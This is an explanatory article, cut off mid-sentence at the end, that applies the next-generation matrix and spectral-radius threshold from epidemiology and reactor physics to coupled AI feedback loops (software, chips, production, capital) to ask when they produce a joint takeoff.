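# Coupled AI feedback loops and the matrix test for a joint takeoff

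## Chain reactions with several groups, and the feedback loops of AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the research that produces their successors. This is an example of a feedback loop, a process in which an increase in something has effects that make it grow faster. AI development contains several such loops. AI can improve the software behind AI models and help engineers design better chips. It could eventually help build more chips, and it adds to the economic output that pays for all of this. Forecasters use "takeoff" for a period in which these loops make AI progress much faster than before.

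The best-known feedback loop in AI development involves software alone: AI writes better AI software, which produces a better AI. Whether that loop is strong enough to sustain itself is a disputed empirical question. But it also interacts with other loops, such as the one through chip design. Better software yields AI that is better at designing chips, and better chips let researchers run more software experiments, so a loop that would fade by itself might be sustained by another. Epidemiologists and reactor physicists studied problems of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI, in diseases that pass between people and mosquitoes and in reactors with two cores. They record how strongly each group affects every other group in a table (a matrix) and calculate its largest eigenvalue. If that number exceeds 1, the whole system grows, even if every part would die out in isolation. The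 matrix test for a joint takeoff applies the same calculation to the loops of AI development.

### One group

A chain reaction proceeds in generations. In an epidemic, each infected person infects some others, who infect others in turn. In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of next-generation members that each member of the current generation produces. Epidemiologists call it the basic reproduction number, R0, and reactor physicists write it as k.

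For a disease with a single infectious stage, the factor is the rate at which an infected person infects others multiplied by the average time people stay infectious. Someone who infects 0.3 people a day for five days produces 1.5 new cases.

A chain reaction grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With a factor of 0.9, 100 cases lead to 90, then 81, then 73, and the outbreak ends after about 1,000 total cases. With a factor of 1.1, the same 100 cases lead to about 985 in the 24th generation. Physicists call a system subcritical if its factor is below 1, critical if exactly 1 (a reactor running at steady power), and supercritical if above 1.

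R0 describes only the start of an outbreak, when practically everyone can still catch the disease. As the epidemic spreads and fewer people remain susceptible, each case produces fewer new ones. An R0 above 1 therefore shows that the disease can start to spread, but not how far it will get.

### Several groups

If the population has two groups that differ in how they catch and pass on the disease, one number can no longer describe how an infected person spreads it, because it matters which group the new cases are in. Epidemiologists instead use a table called the next-generation matrix, K. Its entry in row i and column j, $k_{ij}$, is the average number of new infections in group i caused by one infected member of group j. The diagonal entries (the self-terms) count infections within a group, and the other entries (the cross-terms) count infections from one group to another.

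The sum of a column is the total number of cases that one member of that group causes. The largest column sum is only an upper bound on the R0 of the whole population, and Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) explain why in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*. New cases fall into the groups in different proportions from the cases that caused them, so a group with a high column sum may make up a small part of the next generation.

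Their own definition follows the chain for many generations. They apply K to the first cases m times, take the m-th root of the total growth, and let m go to infinity. The result is the spectral radius of K, which for a matrix with no negative entries is its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some mix of cases x satisfies $Kx = \lambda x$, which means that one generation later the mix has the same proportions and is λ times as large. Under mild technical conditions, the cases settle after a few generations into the mix that belongs to the largest eigenvalue, whatever mix the outbreak started with. The "typical" infected person in the usual verbal definition of R0 can then be defined exactly, as an average over that settled mix.

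In practice, modellers start from rates. Van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, show how to get from the rates to K. They sort infected people into compartments, such as "infected but not yet infectious" and "infectious", and write down two matrices. The entry of F in row i and column j is the rate at which people in compartment j cause new infections in compartment i. V contains the rates at which infected people leave their compartments, through recovery, death or progress to another stage of the disease. The inverse of V then contains durations: its entry in row j and column k is the average time that a person who enters compartment k will spend in compartment j. Multiplying rates by durations gives

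$$K = FV^{-1}, \qquad R_0 = \rho(FV^{-1}),$$

where ρ stands for the spectral radius. This is the single-group product of rate and duration again, with matrices in place of numbers. Van den Driessche and Watmough also prove that the threshold holds in calendar time as well as in generations. The matrix F − V governs the daily growth of a small outbreak, and its eigenvalues all have negative real parts exactly when the spectral radius of K is below 1.

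The choice of what counts as a new infection can change the value of R0 without changing the conditions under which it crosses 1. One of their examples is a tuberculosis model in which some treatments fail and send the patient back to the exposed stage. An analyst could wrongly count a failed treatment as a new infection, or count the progress from exposed to infectious as one. For one set of rates, the correct accounting gives an R0 of 1.25, while the two wrong ones give 1.20 and 1.10. All three versions cross 1 at the same rates, so any of them correctly predicts whether the disease can invade, but only the correct accounting gives the right R0. The same should hold when the method is applied to AI, where there is no settled view of what one "generation" is.

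The test applies only to small disturbances. Van den Driessche and Watmough show that in some models, such as one in which repeated exposure speeds up tuberculosis, a disease with an R0 slightly below 1 still spreads if the initial outbreak is large enough.

### Two subcritical groups that sustain each other

Suppose that each member of group 1 produces 0.7 new members of its own group and 0.5 members of group 2, and that each member of group 2 produces 0.6 of its own group and 0.3 of group 1:

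$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both groups are subcritical on their own. The eigenvalues of K solve $(0.7-\lambda)(0.6-\lambda) - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0$, which simplifies to $\lambda^2 - 1.3\lambda + 0.27 = 0$. The solutions are $(1.3 \pm \sqrt{0.61})/2$, or about 1.04 and 0.26. The spectral radius is 1.04, so the coupled system grows by about 4 percent per generation. An outbreak that starts with 100 members of group 1 runs like this:

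| Generation | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Growth factor | Total without cross-terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 1.20 | 70 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | 129 | 1.08 | 49 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 135.3 | 1.05 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 141.1 | 1.04 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 146.8 | 1.04 | 16.8 |

The early growth factors are misleading. If the process starts instead with 100 members of group 2, whose column adds up to only 0.9, the total falls to 90, stays at 90, and climbs back to 100 only in the fifth generation. The system is still supercritical, but an observer who stopped after two generations would have concluded that it wasn't.

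A general rule follows from the same equation. Write $p(\lambda) = (k_{11}-\lambda)(k_{22}-\lambda) - k_{12}k_{21}$, whose roots are the two eigenvalues. If both self-terms are below 1, the eigenvalues add up to less than 2, so they cannot both exceed 1. One of them exceeds 1 exactly when p(1) is negative, and this means

$$k_{12}k_{21} > (1-k_{11})(1-k_{22}).$$

Two subcritical groups are jointly supercritical when the product of the cross-terms exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-terms multiply to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the shortfalls to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the pair is supercritical.

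This can be shown without algebra, by essentially the argument that Diekmann and colleagues make for groups that mix mostly with their own kind. One member of group 1 starts a chain inside its own group. The group is subcritical, so the chain dies out, after 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.33 members on average, counting the founder. These members produce 3.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.67 members of group 2. Each of those starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 members, which makes about 4.17 in group 2, and these produce 4.17 × 0.3 = 1.25 members of group 1. One founder has led to an average of 1.25 new founders, so the process keeps going. The figure of 1.25 equals 0.15/0.12, and it is larger than 1.04 because it measures growth over a full circuit through both groups, which takes several generations.

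The closer the groups' self-terms are to 1, the less coupling the rule requires. If both self-terms are 0.5, cross-terms just over 0.5 each are enough. If both are 0.95, cross-terms just over 0.05 each are enough, and coupling that weak is easy to overlook. Only the product of the cross-terms matters, so a strong effect in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, as long as the weak one isn't zero.

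To see why, suppose $k_{12}$ is zero, so that group 1 affects group 2 but gets nothing back. The equation becomes $(k_{11}-\lambda)(k_{22}-\lambda) = 0$, and the eigenvalues are the self-terms, 0.7 and 0.6, whatever the size of the remaining cross-term. One-way coupling can therefore greatly increase the number of cases in a subcritical system, but it cannot make the system supercritical. If $k_{21}$ rises from 0.5 to 5, for example, 100 members of group 1 lead to 500, 650 and then 635 cases in group 2 over the next three generations. But group 1 shrinks by 30 percent a generation and nothing replenishes it, so the outbreak ends after about 4,200 cases in group 2.

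It can hide a threshold, however. If group 1 had a self-term of 1.1, the whole system would be supercritical, yet an infection that began in group 2 would die out because it could never reach group 1. Diekmann and colleagues therefore require irreducibility, meaning that infection can get from every group to every other, directly or through intermediaries. An R0 above 1 means that any introduction leads to growth only if this condition holds.

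With three or more groups, testing them in pairs is not enough. If three groups each have a self-term of 0.5 and every cross-term is 0.3, any two of them have a joint factor of 0.8, but all three together have a factor of 1.1.

The joint factor (the spectral radius) equals the sum of the self-terms in the special case where new infections are divided among the groups in the same proportions, whichever group causes them. Two groups with self-terms of 0.6 and 0.5 then have a joint factor of 1.1. In van den Driessche and Watmough's multigroup model, each group contributes its own reproduction number to this sum.

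### Mosquitoes and people

A mosquito-borne disease such as dengue is the extreme case of the two-group rule. People do not infect people in the standard model, and mosquitoes do not infect mosquitoes, so both self-terms are zero. In van den Driessche and Watmough's version, an infected person infects mosquitoes at rate $\beta_m$ for an average time of $1/(b+\gamma)$, where b is the human birth and death rate and γ the rate of recovery. An infected mosquito infects people at rate $\beta_s$ for its remaining life, $1/c$ on average. Their basic reproduction number is

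$$R_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\beta_s}{c} \cdot \frac{\beta_m}{b+\gamma}}.$$

(The paper's verbal explanation swaps the two durations, but the product, and with it R0, comes out the same.)

The square root appears because an infection takes two generations to get from one person to another. Suppose one infected person infects five mosquitoes and one infected mosquito infects 0.4 people. The product is 2, so cases among people double with every round trip, and the growth per generation is √2, or about 1.41. The epidemiologist George Macdonald counted full round trips and would have reported 2. Both conventions give the same threshold, because a positive number exceeds 1 exactly when its square root does.

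The disease spreads because the product of the two cross-terms exceeds 1, which is the general rule's condition when both shortfalls are 1. It spreads even though the average infected mosquito infects fewer than one person. An investigator who studied each species in isolation would find no transmission and could conclude that the disease posed no danger.

### Reactors with two cores

Reactor physics provides the case in which both groups do multiply on their own, but not enough to sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons from a split nucleus are fast. A thermal reactor slows them down with a material such as water or graphite, while a fast reactor does not. In the 1950s the physicist Robert Avery proposed joining a fast and a thermal core in one machine. As he explains in *Coupled Fast-Thermal Power Breeder* (1958), this combines a fast core's high yield of new fuel with a thermal core's long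 neutron lifetime. A long neutron lifetime makes the chain reaction easier to control.

His theory uses four numbers, which are the entries of a two-group next-generation matrix. For each zone, they are the fission neutrons produced there per neutron from the same zone and per neutron from the other zone. *VCTR* (Youinou, Sen and colleagues, 2016), a design study for a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, sets out the theory. If the zones are far apart, each must be critical by itself. If they exchange neutrons, each zone is subcritical alone, and the pair is exactly critical when the product of the two coupling terms equals the product of the amounts by which the two same-zone terms fall short of 1. This is the same as the rule for the two groups above, except for the equals sign, which marks the boundary.

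Youinou and colleagues also work out how errors carry over. In a critical pair, the ratio of the power in the fast zone to the power in the thermal zone is one coupling term divided by the fast zone's shortfall. An error of 0.005 in the fast zone's own factor changes that ratio by about 2.5 percent if the factor is 0.8 and about 10 percent if it is 0.95. The threshold is just as sensitive because it contains the same shortfall, so when a group is close to critical by itself, a small error in measuring its factor makes a large difference to how much coupling the system needs.

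Engineers have built such machines, but not the power stations Avery had in mind. Fast reactors became easier to control as engineers gained experience, so there was no longer a strong argument for coupling them in power stations. Youinou and colleagues name two that ran, a low-power research facility called STEK and the 58-megawatt German reactor KNK-II.

The Deuterium Critical Assembly, a two-region test reactor, provides a numerical example. Hussein, Bonin and Lewis (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Theory of Coupled Reactors*, cite earlier calculations in which the inner, fast core has a multiplication factor of 0.810 on its own, the outer, thermal core has 0.988, and the two together have 1.020. The formula for the largest eigenvalue then implies that the product of the cross-terms is about 0.0067, roughly three times the 0.0023 that the rule requires. If the cross-terms were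 equal, each would be about 0.08, or eight neutrons in the other core for every hundred in this one. That is enough here because the thermal core is nearly critical on its own.

These are computer calculations, and "verification" is too strong a word for the check on them. Hussein and colleagues lacked some details of the reactor's design, including the thickness of the metal around the fuel, and chose values that brought their factors close to the published ones. Even so, their model gave 0.742 for the fast core and 0.998 for the thermal core, which is almost critical alone. The joint factor from the two-core formula differed by 1.6 percent from the one in a direct simulation, and the system exceeds criticality by only about 2 percent. The formula works as an approximation, but this test does not show that it is accurate enough to decide cases close to the threshold. Thayer, Miley and Jones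 (1975) took measurements in a slightly different situation. They pulsed one of two coupled reactors and found that a coupled model agreed well with the neutron levels they recorded, provided that they formulated the coupling term appropriately. Each of their reactors could go critical by itself, however, so the experiment supports the coupled equations but does not test the joint threshold.

People who store nuclear material must account for the same effect. Containers that are each safely subcritical exchange neutrons when they are close together, so safety rules govern both the contents of each container and the distance between containers.

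### The loops of AI development

AI development has no neutrons or patients to count, but it does have quantities that raise one another. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output finances more computing power. Each loop consists of links, a link being the effect of one quantity on the next:

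| Loop | Links in order |
|---|---|
| Software | AI capability → better algorithms, data and post-training methods → newly trained models → AI capability |
| Chip technology | AI capability → more and better research on chips → chips that do more computation each → more computing power → AI capability |
| Chip production | AI capability → automated work in mining, construction and factories → more chip factories → more chips → more computing power → AI capability |
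| Economic | AI capability → economic output → investment in computing power → more computing power → AI capability |

In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research that firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now, and existing factories turn out better chips. As Forethought defines the loop, this research is desk work. In the chip production loop, AI instead increases the number of chips, and the full form of this loop requires robots that build factories, run them and supply them with raw materials. The feedback loops also run at very different speeds, from months to train a new model to years to build a chip factory.

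All of these loops already exist in a weak form. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have some feedback on their own development, and that AI has had it for a long time. The existence of a loop therefore does little to show that there will be a takeoff, just as the existence of a contagious disease does not show that there will be an epidemic. The outcome depends on how much of an initial improvement comes back around the loop, and how much of it goes into the other loops on the way.

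All four loops pass through AI capability, and the last three also pass through computing power, so cross-terms are hard to avoid. A better training algorithm raises capability, and the more capable AI can then be used for chip research as well as software research. The coupling could still run in only one direction. If AI speeds up chip design but better chips do not help software research, the software and chip technology loops cannot together produce a takeoff that neither could sustain alone. If software researchers need better chips for their experiments, the coupling runs both ways. Growth economists represent these connections with a feedback matrix, the counterpart of the next-generation matrix, in which spillovers between sectors, divided by diminishing returns, take the place of infections.

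### Elasticity

To fill in such a matrix, economists need a measure for the strength of a link that works for algorithms, chips and money alike. They use elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with all other inputs held fixed. In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is

$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}.$$

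If $Y = X^{a}$, the elasticity is the exponent $a$. Suppose a research team's output $Y$ depends on its computing power $X$ as $Y = X^{0.5}$. One percent more computing power then gives about half a percent more research, and twice the computing power gives 1.41 times as much. With an elasticity of 1, research would rise in proportion to computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues define the strength of a feedback loop as the product of the elasticities of its links. Suppose a 1 percent gain in AI capability raises chip research by 0.5 percent, 1 percent more chip research raises chip performance by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more chip performance raises AI capability by 0.6 percent. The original gain then leads to a further gain in AI capability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 percent. If any link has an elasticity of zero, the strength of the whole loop is zero. Elasticities may also change as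 the quantities grow, so a loop strength measured this year need not hold next year. For example, a team with plenty of computing power and too few researchers will get less and less out of each additional chip.

The threshold of 1 means something slightly different for technology than for disease. Patients recover and stop infecting people, so an epidemic with a factor below 1 shrinks. A better algorithm remains in use after its discovery, so AI technology can keep improving even when its total feedback elasticity is below 1. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if outside inputs stay constant, the percentage rate of improvement falls when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

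## Putting the loops into one matrix

Elasticities multiply along a single loop, but software, chips and capital each belong to several loops. Growth economists therefore write one equation for each technology and collect the exponents in a matrix. A single equation already shows most of the important behaviour.

### One loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, for instance the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. A standard model of its improvement is

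$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta},$$

where β stands for diminishing returns, meaning how much harder further improvement becomes as software advances. Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate is $S^{-\beta}$. It follows that each doubling of S takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before.

If β is positive, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β = 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and S rises by the same amount every year. If β is zero, all doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. If β is negative, the doublings get faster, which economists call hyperbolic growth. With β = −0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. These durations form a geometric series with a finite sum, so S passes every finite level before a fixed date. If S starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 percent a year, that date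 is two years away.

Modellers don't expect anything to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought essay, compares hyperbolic growth with exponential growth in biology. An exponential can describe the early part of a process very well even though a limit later flattens the curve, and a hyperbola can do the same over a large range of capabilities.

A negative β may look strange, since ideas usually get harder to find. It can arise because AI does the research. Suppose the amount of AI research labour is computing power C times software efficiency S, and research output rises with labour to the power η. This exponent is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The equation becomes

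$$\frac{dS}{dt} = (CS)^{\eta} S^{1-\beta} = C^{\eta} S^{1+\eta-\beta}.$$

When computing power is fixed, this has the same form as before, but with β − η in place of β. Growth is hyperbolic if η is larger than β, or equivalently if r = η/β is above 1. Here r is the returns to research, the percentage by which software eventually improves for each 1% increase in research effort.

If η is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.2, while the exponent on S is 1.1. Both describe the same loop and always fall on the same side of 1, but they differ in size. The same thing happens with matrices.

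### Two technologies that speed each other up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work with an "innovation network", in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. The smallest interesting case has two sectors, software (S) and chip quality (H, the computation that one chip can do):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta_S} H^{\phi_{SH}}, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = H^{1-\beta_H} S^{\phi_{HS}}.$$

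The exponents φ are spillovers. If chips get one percent better, software progress speeds up by $\phi_{SH}$ percent. As in the next-generation matrix, the first subscript is the affected sector and the second is the sector that causes the effect. Each β is net of any help that a sector gives to its own research.

Take β = 1 for software, β = 0.2 for chips, and 0.5 for both spillovers. These are illustrative numbers and not estimates. Alone, each technology improves at an ever lower percentage rate. To find out what they do together, write $g_S$ and $g_H$ for the two growth rates and ask how fast the growth rates themselves change. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

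$$\frac{\dot g_S}{g_S} = \phi_{SH}\, g_H - \beta_S\, g_S, \qquad \frac{\dot g_H}{g_H} = \phi_{HS}\, g_S - \beta_H\, g_H,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time. Software progress accelerates only if chips grow more than $\beta_S/\phi_{SH} = 2$ times as fast as software. Otherwise software gets harder to improve faster than better chips can make up for. Chip progress accelerates only if chips grow less than $\phi_{HS}/\beta_H = 2.5$ times as fast as software. So both technologies can accelerate together if the ratio of their growth rates lies between 2 and 2.5. Such a window exists exactly when $\beta_S/\phi_{SH} < \phi_{HS}/\beta_H$, and this rearranges to

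$$\phi_{SH}\,\phi_{HS} > \beta_S\,\beta_H.$$

For a joint takeoff, the product of the spillovers must exceed the product of the diminishing returns. Epidemiology and reactor physics use the same rule for two coupled groups. The spillovers correspond to the cross-terms, and each β is the amount by which a group's own multiplication factor falls short of 1. In the example, the product of the spillovers is 0.25 and the product of the diminishing returns is 0.2, so the condition is met.

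The system always enters the window, because the ratio $g_H/g_S$ always drifts to $(\phi_{HS}+\beta_S)/(\phi_{SH}+\beta_H)$, which is 1.5/0.7, or about 2.14. From then on, the growth rate of software rises at one fourteenth of its own square. If software is then improving at 50 percent a year, its growth rate doubles in 14 years and, in the equations, becomes infinite in 28.

The start can look quite different. Suppose both technologies begin by improving 50 percent a year. Chip progress speeds up at once, but software progress slows for nearly five years, to about 35 percent a year. By then software is more than six times as good as at the start, and chips are almost twenty times as good. Software progress then begins to accelerate, and the equations reach infinity after about 47 years. Someone who followed only software during the first five years would think the feedback loop was fading.

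### The exponent matrix and the feedback matrix

There are two natural ways to put this model into a matrix. The exponent matrix simply collects the exponents in the two equations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-\beta_S & \phi_{SH} \\ \phi_{HS} & 1-\beta_H \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) state the test in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, slides that preceded the paper: the system reaches infinity in finite time if the exponent matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. Here the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 0.8\lambda - 0.25 = 0$, and the larger one is about 1.04.

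The feedback matrix F divides each spillover by the diminishing returns of the sector that receives it. (It is unrelated to the matrix of infection rates that epidemiologists also call F.)

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \phi_{SH}/\beta_S \\ \phi_{HS}/\beta_H & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 2.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's entries are long-run responses. If something permanently raised the growth rate of chip quality by one percentage point, software would eventually grow half a point faster. That extra software growth would eventually add 1.25 points to the growth of chip quality, more than the original one-point increase. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of 1.25, about 1.12.

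So the same model gives 1.04 or 1.12. Neither number is wrong, and further choices of bookkeeping produce more of them:

| Bookkeeping | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Exponent matrix | 1.04 |
| Exponent matrix, with chip quality replaced by its square | 1.02 |
| Feedback matrix | 1.12 |
| Feedback matrix, with software's help to its own research listed as a spillover of 0.5 and its diminishing returns raised to 1.5 | 1.09 |
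| Feedback over one full round trip | 1.25 |

Replacing chip quality by its square can be a realistic change of measure. An engineer could measure progress by how narrow the lines on a chip are or by how many transistors fit on a given area, and the second measure goes up roughly with the square of the first. The exponent matrix gives a different eigenvalue for each measure, but the feedback matrix gives the same one, because the change of scale multiplies one of its entries and divides another by the same number. This is a good reason to prefer the feedback matrix, though its eigenvalue still depends on whether an analyst counts software's help to itself as a spillover or as weaker diminishing returns.

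Next-generation matrices have the same property, for the same reason. The threshold depends only on the balance between what raises growth and what lowers it, and there are many ways to divide that balance into "new infections" and "removals". The exponent matrix counts the full exponents as new infections and 1 per sector as removals. The feedback matrix counts only the spillovers as new infections and β as removals. Van den Driessche and Watmough's threshold result covers every division in which the new part has no negative entries and the removals alone would make everything die out, so the resulting values of R0 all cross 1 together. This is why their tuberculosis example can have three values of R0, and why Macdonald's R0 for mosquito-borne disease can be the square of the next-generation value.

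For the same reason, figures from two models cannot be compared unless the models share their bookkeeping. If one team reports 1.12 and another 1.04, the second may have studied an equally explosive system, or even the same one. The 1.12 also doesn't mean growth of 12 percent a year, or that the system is 12 percent of the way to some endpoint. Each number has an exact meaning within its own model. Dividing every spillover by 1.12, a cut of about 11 percent, would bring the example to the threshold. Adding 0.04 to both diminishing returns would also do this, and this 0.04 is the excess in the exponent matrix. If a modeller reports how much a particular link would have to weaken to reach the threshold, readers can check that against data, which they cannot do with an eigenvalue alone.

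The exponent matrix also has a trap. If β is above 1, the corresponding diagonal entry is negative, and the matrix is no longer a next-generation matrix of any kind. The slides of Davidson and colleagues contain an example, a standard model of the whole economy in which ideas and capital raise each other. Its diminishing returns are 3.4 for ideas and 0.6 for capital, its spillovers are 0.1 from capital to ideas and 1 from ideas to capital, and its exponent matrix is

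$$\begin{pmatrix} -2.4 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about 0.44 and −2.44. The test uses the largest real eigenvalue, 0.44, so a program that returns the largest absolute value, 2.44, would wrongly indicate an explosion. The system is far below the threshold, since the product of the spillovers is 0.1 and the product of the diminishing returns is 2.04. The feedback matrix avoids this error because it has no negative entries as long as every β is positive. Its largest eigenvalue here is 0.22.

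### Below, at and above 1

The same reasoning works for any number of sectors. Suppose that the outside research effort, for example the number of human researchers, grows at a constant rate n, and that it enters sector i with exponent $\eta_i$. The growth rate of each sector then obeys

$$\frac{\dot g_i}{g_i} = \eta_i n + \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{ij}\, g_j - \beta_i\, g_i.$$

Proposition 1 of Davidson and colleagues sorts these systems by the spectral radius of the feedback matrix, ρ(F).

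If ρ(F) is below 1, the economy settles on balanced growth, a path on which every quantity grows at a constant percentage rate. Setting the left side of the equation to zero and writing $r_i = \eta_i/\beta_i$ gives $g = rn + Fg$, and so

$$g = (I-F)^{-1}\, r\, n,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The vector rn contains the growth that outside research would produce in each sector without spillovers. The inverse adds the consequences, because it equals the infinite sum $I + F + F^2 + F^3 + \dots$. The first term is the direct effect, the second is what each sector passes on to the others, the third is what those pass on in turn, and so on. The sum converges only if ρ(F) is below 1.

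This multiplier can be very large. If both spillovers in the example fall from 0.5 to 0.4, their product is 0.16, below the threshold of 0.2. If outside research would make software grow by 1 percent a year and chips by 5 percent without spillovers, these spillovers raise the rates to 15 and 35 percent. Spillovers of 0.44 raise them to 100 and 225 percent. The rates go to infinity as the spillovers approach about 0.447, and at 0.5 the formula gives negative growth rates, a sign that no balanced path exists. A subcritical system close to the threshold can therefore grow extremely fast, so a high growth rate alone is not evidence that a system has crossed it.

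The simplest case of this multiplier has one sector. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economics literature, considers an economy in which machines can replace workers completely but land remains fixed. Output grows at the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. If automation raises that share from 33 to 95 percent, with the other 5 percent going to land, the divisor falls from 0.67 to 0.05 and growth becomes about thirteen times as fast. Growth remains exponential because a feedback of 0.95 is still below 1.

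If ρ(F) is exactly 1 and outside inputs are constant, growth rates are constant too, so the system sustains exponential growth. If outside inputs are growing instead, growth rates rise exponentially, and technology grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

If ρ(F) is above 1, growth rates rise without limit and the solution to the equations reaches infinity at a finite date, whether or not outside inputs grow.

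The last case has a short proof. If every sector affects every other, directly or through intermediaries, there is a mix of positive growth rates w for which Fw = ρw. Call the sector whose actual growth rate is smallest relative to its share in this mix the slowest. All the other sectors are growing at least as fast relative to the mix, so the spillovers that reach the slowest sector add up to at least $\rho\beta_i g_i$. Its diminishing returns subtract $\beta_i g_i$, so its growth rate increases at a proportional rate of at least $(\rho-1)\beta_i g_i$, which is positive when ρ is above 1. The faster it grows, the faster it accelerates, as in the single loop with a negative β. The slowest sector may change, but the bound applies to whichever sector is slowest, so all of them reach infinity.

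The same argument applied to the fastest sector shows why growth doesn't explode when ρ is below 1. The spillovers that reach this sector add up to at most $\rho\beta_i g_i$, which is less than the drag from diminishing returns, so its growth rate must fall once it is much higher than outside inputs can support.

### Capital as one more sector

Capital fits into the matrix like a technology. Suppose that output depends on ideas A, capital K and a fixed labour force, with exponent σ on ideas and exponent a on capital, and that people invest a constant share of output. Capital then grows in proportion to $A^{\sigma}K^{a}$, minus depreciation. Its diminishing returns are 1 − a, and it receives a spillover of σ from ideas. If research uses capital with exponent b, ideas receive a spillover of b in return. With diminishing returns of $\beta_A$ in research, the two-sector rule gives

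$$\sigma b > (1-a)\,\beta_A.$$

Aghion, Jones and Jones published this condition in a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, years before the work on AI feedback matrices. They interpret a and b as the fractions of tasks that machines perform in production and in research. Partial automation can then be enough for hyperbolic growth. If machines do half the tasks in both and $\beta_A$ is also 0.5, this happens whenever σ is above 0.5.

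Their proof contained an error, which the economist Phil Trammell found and repaired. As Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports, one of the authors, Charles Jones, suspected that there was a cleaner argument and put the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, in December 2025. He published its answer. The model replaces K by $k = K^{1-a}$ and A by $y = A^{\beta_A}$, and the diminishing returns disappear from both equations. Apart from depreciation and constant factors, what remains is

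$$\dot k = y^{p}, \qquad \dot y = k^{q}, \qquad pq = \frac{\sigma b}{(1-a)\beta_A}.$$

All the feedback is now in the two cross-terms. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives an equation in y alone, and beyond some level y grows at least as fast as a constant times a power of y. That power exceeds 1 exactly when pq does, in which case y reaches infinity in finite time. The note calls pq the loop gain. It equals the product of the two entries in the feedback matrix, and therefore the square of the matrix's spectral radius.

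The note mentions depreciation only in a remark, which claims that it leaves the threshold unchanged. This holds even in the extreme case where capital wears out so fast that it stays proportional to current investment. Then k is proportional to $y^{p}$ and y grows at a rate proportional to $y^{pq}$, so y still reaches infinity in finite time if pq is above 1.

Adding capital can push a subcritical pair over the threshold. Take software and chips with spillovers of 0.4, where F has a spectral radius of 0.89. Let capital enter research in both sectors with exponent 0.1, let one percent better software or chips raise output by 0.15 percent, and let capital have a share of 0.4 in production. The three-sector feedback matrix, in the order software, chips, capital, is

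$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 2 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The full matrix has a spectral radius of 1.02. Software and capital alone would give 0.16, and chips and capital 0.35, so the loops through capital look negligible until the matrix includes software, chips and capital together. Davidson and colleagues call this kind of loop an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Here it reinforces a technological loop between research sectors. They also let AI take over a share of the work in each sector, and with their assumptions the threshold becomes a sum of loop strengths.

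The feedback model assumes a constant investment share, but people who expect to be rich soon might save less. Trammell and Korinek examine this in an economy where machines can build machines and their productivity keeps rising. The return on saving equals that productivity, so as it rises, people who invest optimally plan for their consumption to grow at an ever higher rate. They conclude that under standard preferences, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop the economy from accelerating. The exception is a population whose willingness to postpone consumption shrinks towards zero quickly enough as it gets richer. This result supports the constant share in the feedback model but doesn't prove it, because their economy assumes that machines substitute for workers, and it accelerates without reaching infinity.

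### How far the parallel with epidemics goes

The threshold carries over exactly, and the multiplier $(I-F)^{-1}$ also has a counterpart. When infected travellers arrive at a steady rate in a population with a factor below 1, they maintain a steady number of cases, larger than the number of travellers, just as a steadily growing number of researchers maintains steady growth.

Above the threshold, the epidemic and growth models behave differently, because the next-generation matrix acts on numbers of cases and the feedback matrix acts on growth rates. An epidemic with a factor of 1.12 grows by 12 percent per generation, and that percentage stays the same until people become immune. In the growth model, the growth rates increase.

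They also increase faster and faster. With constant outside inputs, the equation for growth rates becomes

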